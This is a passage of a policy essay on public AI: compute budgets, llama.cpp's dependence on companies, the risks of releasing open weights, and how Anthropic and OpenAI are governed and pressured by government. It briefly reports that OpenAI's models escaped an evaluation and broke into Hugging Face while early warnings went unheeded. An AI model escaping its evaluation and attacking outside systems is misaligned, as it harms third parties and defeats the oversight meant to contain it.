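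California passed a law in 2025 that set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and report by January 2027. The law made the work depend on later funding, so the state has only a plan for the cluster so far. In Europe, the European Commission announced in 2025 that it wanted to mobilise 20 billion euros for a few very large computing centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. That figure includes money the Commission hopes private investors will provide, so it is a poor guide to what the public has spent or will own.

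Converting each budget into days of OpenAI's 2025 spending puts the sums in proportion.

| Public or non-profit budget | Amount per year | Days of OpenAI's 2025 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI, if it reaches its goal | $500 million | 5.4 |
| NAIRR, as the task force proposed | $433 million | 4.7 |
| Current AI, if it spent all its 2026 commitments in one year | $400 million | 4.3 |

The European plan would cost roughly two thirds of what OpenAI spent in 2025, but spread over several years and sites. None of these programmes could pay for a frontier model, and most were never meant to. A public budget of $400 million could still pay for more than 20 training efforts at the estimated cost of Apertus. Lack of money therefore explains why public models are behind OpenAI's, but it does not explain well why there are so few of them.

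### Who keeps the software running

A government that avoids commercial models may still depend on companies for the software that runs open ones. Branco and colleagues ran their Portuguese chatbot on llama.cpp, a free program that lets people run models on their own computers. Georgi Gerganov wrote it in March 2023 so that Meta's Llama could run without expensive graphics chips. The program stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model small enough for an ordinary computer's memory but somewhat less accurate.

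*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines 7,681 changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. The share made by independent contributors fell from about 65% in the first months to about 30% by 2026, as company employees and the core team took over more of the work.

The companies that publish models make few of the changes to them. Among the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the typical owner contributed none, and owners made only 6.7% of the changes overall. Volunteers and the core team make most of the rest, which saves the owners money. Chip makers contribute far more than the owners because they want models to run well on their products.

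Nvidia's influence is growing even in the part of llama.cpp that uses Vulkan, a common standard for programming graphics chips from any maker. By 2026 Nvidia's engineers were writing about half of the changes to this code, and at least one of their additions works only on Nvidia hardware. Another developer immediately asked for a version that would work on other makers' chips.

In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face, which hosts Apertus and most other open models. Lee and colleagues worry that one company now influences where people find models, how they convert them and what program they use to run them. Hugging Face's investors include Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, though it reportedly turned down another $500 million from Nvidia to avoid having one dominant investor.

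This is a milder kind of dependence than renting a closed model. The program is still free under the same licence, so anyone who dislikes Hugging Face's decisions can copy the code and develop it separately. But somebody would have to do the work, and the early investors' money had not been enough to give the project a lasting home. Counting code changes also doesn't prove who has power, since one change can matter more than a hundred others.

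Lee and colleagues propose three remedies:

- The Federal Trade Commission could study how far open models depend on one company's formats and software.
- Developers who release large models could have to provide tested software for at least one alternative to Nvidia's chips.
- Governments could pay for upkeep, as the US National Science Foundation already does for some open-source projects.

Paying for upkeep looks like the best value, since it would help every user of open models for a small fraction of the cost of training one. The requirement on developers could backfire if it also applied to universities or small companies, or if it led a company not to publish its model.

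Apertus depends on others for more than software. Alps uses Nvidia chips. The part of Apertus that turns images into tokens comes from a Chinese model, Emu3.5, and the team used Alibaba's software to turn written conversations into speech for training. These dependencies don't let Alibaba or Nvidia switch Apertus off, but the next version would be harder to build if other developers stopped sharing their work, so Apertus only partly protects against that.

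### Released weights and safety

The strongest argument against sharing models concerns safety. A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, check prompts and outputs, and ban customers who misuse it. When someone downloads the weights, only the first of these protections remains, and they can weaken it with further training. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can publish a safer version but cannot delete the old copies.

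The Apertus team faces this problem even with ordinary privacy requests. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the download page for the small model, promises new weights at least twice a year to account for requests to remove personal data. It strongly advises users to replace their copy every six months, but nobody can make them. The page also asks for an email address and agreement to a usage policy before a download, but this will not stop anyone determined, because the licence lets people pass copies on.

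Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it. In the Portuguese test, Llama 3.3 left 92% of the 61 unsuitable questions unanswered, while Gervásio, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training in Portuguese, left 87% unanswered. The difference is only three questions, and the smaller versions showed no change, so this is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that a public agency should retest a model after adapting it instead of relying on the original developer's tests.

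Criminals are already using open models. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but were not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

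This is evidence of harm, but it does not show that closing open models would have stopped the attacks, since some attackers used resold access instead. Defenders also benefit from open models. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, writes that Apertus could help organisations defend themselves but could also help criminals. A hospital can run a model on its own computers to look for weaknesses without showing its network to an outside company. Attackers may still gain more at first, because a small hospital can take months to fix a weakness that an attacker can exploit in minutes.

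The danger of releasing a model's weights depends on what people can already download. An attacker gains little from Apertus, because much stronger open models from Chinese companies are free. But a public model at the frontier would give attackers something they could not get elsewhere, so the case for publishing a public model's weights weakens as the model improves. This problem would apply most directly to the "capstone" model that Sieker and colleagues propose, which would be permanently open and close to the best private models.

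The United Nations has run into a similar conflict. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard that requires digital public goods to be open and to avoid doing harm. No AI system has yet qualified. In the foreword, two officials of the Asian Development Bank, which helped fund the study, warn that requiring developers to release all their data and weights could lead to misuse.

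### Should governments restrict open weights?

The US government considered restricting open models in 2024. Lee and colleagues describe how Meta told officials that open models helped innovation and American leadership, while the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged caution about biological risks. The government's final report supported open models but recommended collecting evidence in case restrictions became necessary. The debate has resumed in 2026, when models are much stronger and Chinese companies make most of the popular open ones.

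Those Chinese models are the main obstacle to a ban. American law could stop Meta or a university from publishing weights, but it could not delete copies already in circulation or stop a company in Hangzhou from releasing more. Forbidding Americans to use Chinese models would mostly affect people who obey the law. It would also protect the American companies that sell closed models, which is a reason to examine who supports it.

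Supporters of restrictions can answer that delay gives organisations time to fix their software. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, and Anthropic let selected organisations make fixes before it released Claude Mythos Preview's abilities more widely. If nobody publishes equally capable weights during those months, fewer systems will be vulnerable when somebody does. This is a good argument for restricting the few models that are clearly ahead of every open one, but not for restricting a model like Apertus. A rule based on tested abilities would distinguish between them, while a rule based on size might not, because smaller models keep improving.

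### Public models with closed weights

A government could avoid the problem by running a public model without publishing it. Everyone could use the service free or at cost. Elected officials or an independent board could oversee it, and outside experts could test it and publish their findings. The operator could block attackers and correct mistakes for everyone at once.

Closed weights would take away much of what people now like about Apertus. Ticino could not translate its documents in its own offices, Singapore could not adapt the model to Lao or Burmese, and nobody could carry on if a later government closed the service. The operator would also have to watch what people typed in order to catch misuse, so the state might see citizens' questions about their health, their debts or their politics. (For safeguards against that, see *Who would hold control, and what can be enacted?*)

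Some of these losses are avoidable. The operator could give copies to a few public bodies, such as hospitals and cantons, on condition that they keep them secure, though each copy would be another target for thieves. It could also publish the weights later, once other developers had released equally capable models. The release would then add little to what attackers could already do, and if open models stay about four months behind, the wait would be short. If they fall much further behind, the public would have to wait longer for its own model, or accept more risk to get it sooner.

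## Who would hold control, and what can be enacted?

Whoever runs a closed model decides what it will answer, who may use it and what happens to the records of people's questions. In a private company, those decisions ultimately belong to whoever can appoint and dismiss the directors. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the market leaders, ordinary shareholders don't have that power.

### Anthropic's two controlling shares

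Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock. Two of the classes consist of a single share each, and neither share pays its holder anything. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds one and uses it to elect most of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors who bought stock in November hold the remaining 49.9% of those votes.

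Four of Anthropic's seven founders can outvote every other shareholder if they agree. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders can give away nearly all their stock without losing the power to outvote other shareholders, which ends only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

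Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form does not make directors directly accountable to the public, and gives that as a reason for creating the trust. Neither voters nor customers chose the trustees, who include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

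Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trustees look better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. If so, the trust could probably restrain a chief executive the staff distrusted, but not founders the staff supported.

Lichtenberg also reports that Anthropic put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund, the same fraction that Sam Altman suggested companies give the government. But the shares in Anthropic's fund carry no votes, so they can pay for good works without giving outsiders a say in what the company does.

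### OpenAI's Foundation

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company that sells ChatGPT and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold its stake.

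The public has more legal influence over OpenAI than over Anthropic, because state attorneys general oversee charities. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes more than a year of investigation and negotiation before the state accepted the reorganisation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the change, counts 20 concessions. It considers the most important one to be the requirement that directors ignore shareholders' returns when they decide on safety. A committee of the Foundation can also halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally delayed models twice.

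The weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Critics at *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) count only two of the 11 who do not. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline OpenAI had agreed with California. The safety committee is made up of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff.

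The committee faced a serious test in July, when OpenAI's models escaped an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its models were responsible. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

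Outside officials have been more visible. Stan (2026) reports in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI in June over user safety, data practices and child protection. Delaware subpoenaed the company in November, a year after approving its reorganisation, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

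Charitable control has not yet sent much money to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it made about $41 million in grants that year. That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. The Foundation received its present stake only that October, so the comparison is a little harsh.

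### How many votes would a public stake carry?

These structures complicate Bernie Sanders's plan to obtain half the votes by taking half the shares. His bill would give the Treasury the same mix of share classes as the existing owners, but Anthropic cannot have two shares that each carry 50.1% of the vote. If the Treasury received only ordinary voting shares, half of them would carry about 25% of the votes, and the trust would still choose most of the board. At OpenAI, even a majority of ordinary shares would not let the Treasury appoint a director while the Foundation kept its special rights. Congress would have to rewrite the companies' charters as well as take their stock.

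| Arrangement | Who picks the people in charge | What a citizen can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic today | Trustees pick most directors, and founders decide most other votes | Use a rival, or buy shares that can't win a vote |
| OpenAI today | The Foundation picks every director | Use a rival, or complain to a state attorney general |
| A 5% public stake | The same people as today | Perhaps receive some money |
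| A 50% public stake | A federal commission would share the choice, if Congress rewrote the charters | Vote for the politicians who choose the commission |
| A publicly run model | Ministers or an independent board | Vote, sue, or use a private rival |

### A government that owns the answers

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and used to be his AI adviser, attacked Sanders's plan in June. *David Sacks Warns Govt AI Control Risks 'CCP-Style' System* (ANI, 2026) reports his warning that it could bring a "CCP-style social credit system" to the US, in which the state, as under the Chinese Communist Party, monitors people and rewards or punishes them for their conduct. He said AI would "curate reality". Sacks also warned against nationalisation, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). In R Street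 Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer makes a wider case against political control, arguing that every major technology eventually attracts calls for central management.

The danger is clearest when nearly everyone uses one government assistant. Someone who asks it about a candidate's record gets a single answer, with no rival newspaper's front page to compare it with. A small change in the model's instructions could tilt that answer for millions of people at once. The operator would also have a record of their questions. If the same system then decided whose taxes to audit, there would be no clerk to refuse an improper order.

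Private owners can also bias a chatbot's answers. In May 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions and began publishing those instructions. But users could leave Grok for ChatGPT, and xAI couldn't arrest or tax anyone. Sacks's argument is therefore strongest against a state that runs the only good model, and much weaker against a public service with private rivals. It also applies less directly to public shareholdings, because holding half the votes would not automatically let officials read people's conversations.

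Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, worries instead that a government with so much control would have reasons to keep the companies from failing. Sanders's bill would forbid the fund to bail them out, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Congress could still rescue them with other money.

### Pressure on a company the government did not own

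A government can put heavy pressure on an AI company without owning any of it. In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government contract was worth only about a day of Anthropic's current revenue, but the label could do more damage because it threatened sales to every business that worked for the armed forces.

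Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the February break. Because the government had several suppliers, it was less exposed to Anthropic's refusal, but this did little to protect the company from government action. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed that contract.

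Under public ownership, a commission with half the votes might have backed Anthropic's limits in this dispute, or the President might have chosen commissioners who would drop them. An independent company could at least sue the Defense Department, which a government-controlled board seems less likely to do.

### Which safeguard answers which danger

An independent board is the usual protection against ministers who want to change what a public service tells people. The BBC's charter provides for editorial independence, but the British government has a large part in choosing its chair and sets the licence fee that funds it. To be more independent than the BBC, a public model would need a budget fixed for several years and directors whose terms outlast an election.

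Boards do less to protect the questions people ask, because a later government can change the rules. American law bars the Census Bureau from sharing individual answers with other agencies, but Congress suspended that protection during the Second World War, and the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. An operator that deletes conversations quickly has nothing to hand over. Organisations with the most sensitive records can avoid the problem by running an open model themselves, as Ticino's migration office does.

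Having several providers is the best protection against slanted information, because people can compare answers and switch. This works only if the public service does not drive out the private ones, and if schools and government offices don't make everyone use the same model.

Courts are good at stopping an open punishment, like the one Anthropic suffered, but a voter who receives a summary that an official has slightly biased will probably never know to sue. If the operator publishes the model's instructions, the changes to them and every request from a minister, journalists can look for interference. Publishing the weights would let outsiders test the model itself, but for frontier models this would also help attackers. Giving independent auditors access to the weights would be a reasonable compromise, provided that ministers did not choose the auditors.

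### Public stakes in Washington, June to December

In a New York Times essay on 1 June 2026, Sanders announced his plan for a 50% stake. Altman asked to see him that week, and they talked for nearly an hour. According to Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, Altman said he also wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but could not support 50%. Sanders's spokesman said that Altman had not committed to any of the senator's main points.

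On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. According to CNBC's sources, as summarised in PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026), he had been discussing a stake in OpenAI with the company for more than a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, describes pressure from Trump's own supporters, including attacks on AI companies on Steve Bannon's programme. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate shares while Anthropic stayed out of the plan.

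Sanders released the text of his bill later in June, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. By 2 July, discussion had moved to a much smaller government stake. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a Financial Times report that Altman had floated a 5% stake in each leading company. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raised the question of the government regulating companies it partly owns.

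Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI, which Altman's 5% would not provide. Under Altman's figure the public would share in the money, while Sanders's larger figure is meant to give it a share of control.

A voluntary deal would also need a legal mechanism. The government got its 10% of Intel in 2025 by converting subsidies that Congress had already approved, but OpenAI had no comparable subsidies. In June, Stan (2026) wrote in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed. PYMNTS adds that the reports did not specify whether the income would go to the Treasury, where Congress would have to decide how to spend it, or to a separate fund.

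The July accounts describe a proposal, not a signed agreement. On 29 September Trump met AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, at the White House. Anthropic filed to go public four weeks later, and none of its five classes of stock was for the government.

Delay has made a donation more expensive. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June, so donating 5% would have cost its owners $42.5 billion. By November, the same stake would have cost them $20 billion more. Anthropic's case is even harder, because a tax paid in new shares would now fall partly on the investors who bought its stock in November.

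The Congress elected in November meets in January 2027. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed will lapse, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his. A friendlier majority could hold hearings and bring it to a vote, but Trump remains President until January 2029 and can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A small stake that Trump negotiates himself is therefore more likely in the next two years than the half that Sanders wants.

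### Money, opinion and state law

Sanders complains that AI companies can spend heavily against politicians who oppose them. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York politician who had made AI regulation part of his campaign for Congress. Anthropic has spent on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation.

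These sums are small compared with the money at stake. Sanders's tax would cost OpenAI's present owners about $625 billion at November's valuation. Political spending that cut the chance of such a tax by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $625 million to them, five times what Leading the Future raised.

Public opinion limits how much political influence money can buy, but it favours regulation more clearly than public ownership. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development. In another Gallup poll that year, 39% had a positive view of socialism. Neither question was about shares in AI companies, and people might answer differently if a question mentioned a $1,000 cheque. Cappelletti and Kim cite a Harvard poll in which about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. This gives politicians a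 reason to offer a policy, but it doesn't determine which one.

The companies also want fewer state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 members of Congress released a bipartisan framework that would temporarily override many of those laws.

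Much of the outside oversight of OpenAI comes from the states, and a federal law could weaken it. California can penalise the company for breaking the safety framework it publishes to comply with state law. Not For Private Gain complains that this framework is narrower than the one OpenAI already had. Even so, a federal law that removed the penalties would make the framework harder to enforce. OpenAI's concessions to the attorneys general would probably survive, since they rest mainly on charity and company law. States could probably also go on building public computers, because paying for a service is different from regulating a company.

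### Contracts and purchases

Workers can win some control without changing who owns the models. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days. The agreement that followed barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and required studios to tell writers when material given to them was AI-generated. It did not settle whether companies may train models on scripts.

Few other workers have that bargaining power. About 10% of American employees belong to a union, and about 6% of those in private companies do. Freelance translators and illustrators are in an even weaker position because competition law discourages them from bargaining together. A union contract binds only the employers that sign it, so a client that hasn't signed one can still replace a freelancer with a chatbot.

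Public purchasing is quicker, since agencies already buy AI. In August 2025 the US government arranged for federal agencies to use ChatGPT for a year at $1 per agency, and Anthropic made a similar offer. Agencies could ask for terms more useful than a low introductory price, such as the right to audit the service or to move their data and software to another supplier.

The same power can serve political ends. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A later president could replace that order with one that favoured open models or public hosting, and their successor could reverse it.

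### Why India moved faster

India has gone further than the US in paying for shared computing. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion, over five years. By late 2025 the programme offered researchers and start-ups about 38,000 AI chips at around 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. It also promised about 9.9 billion rupees, or roughly $110 million, to BharatGen, a public project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay to build models for Indian languages. That sum is more than six times the estimated computing cost of Apertus.

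The politics were easier, probably because the programme created few losers. India had no company with a leading general model whose owners would have to give up shares. Private cloud companies receive public money for supplying the chips, and start-ups get cheaper computing. India also has 22 officially recognised languages, many of which American companies had served poorly. The cabinet could act through an ordinary spending programme, whereas Sanders needs Congress to take property from some of the richest companies in the world.

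This approach is politically easy, but it gives the government limited control. The government rents much of its computing capacity from private suppliers, who rely on foreign chips, and some of the start-ups it helps may keep their best models closed. American supporters of public AI could probably get a similar computing programme through Congress more easily than a 50% stake in AI companies, but the programme would give the public no vote at OpenAI or Anthropic.
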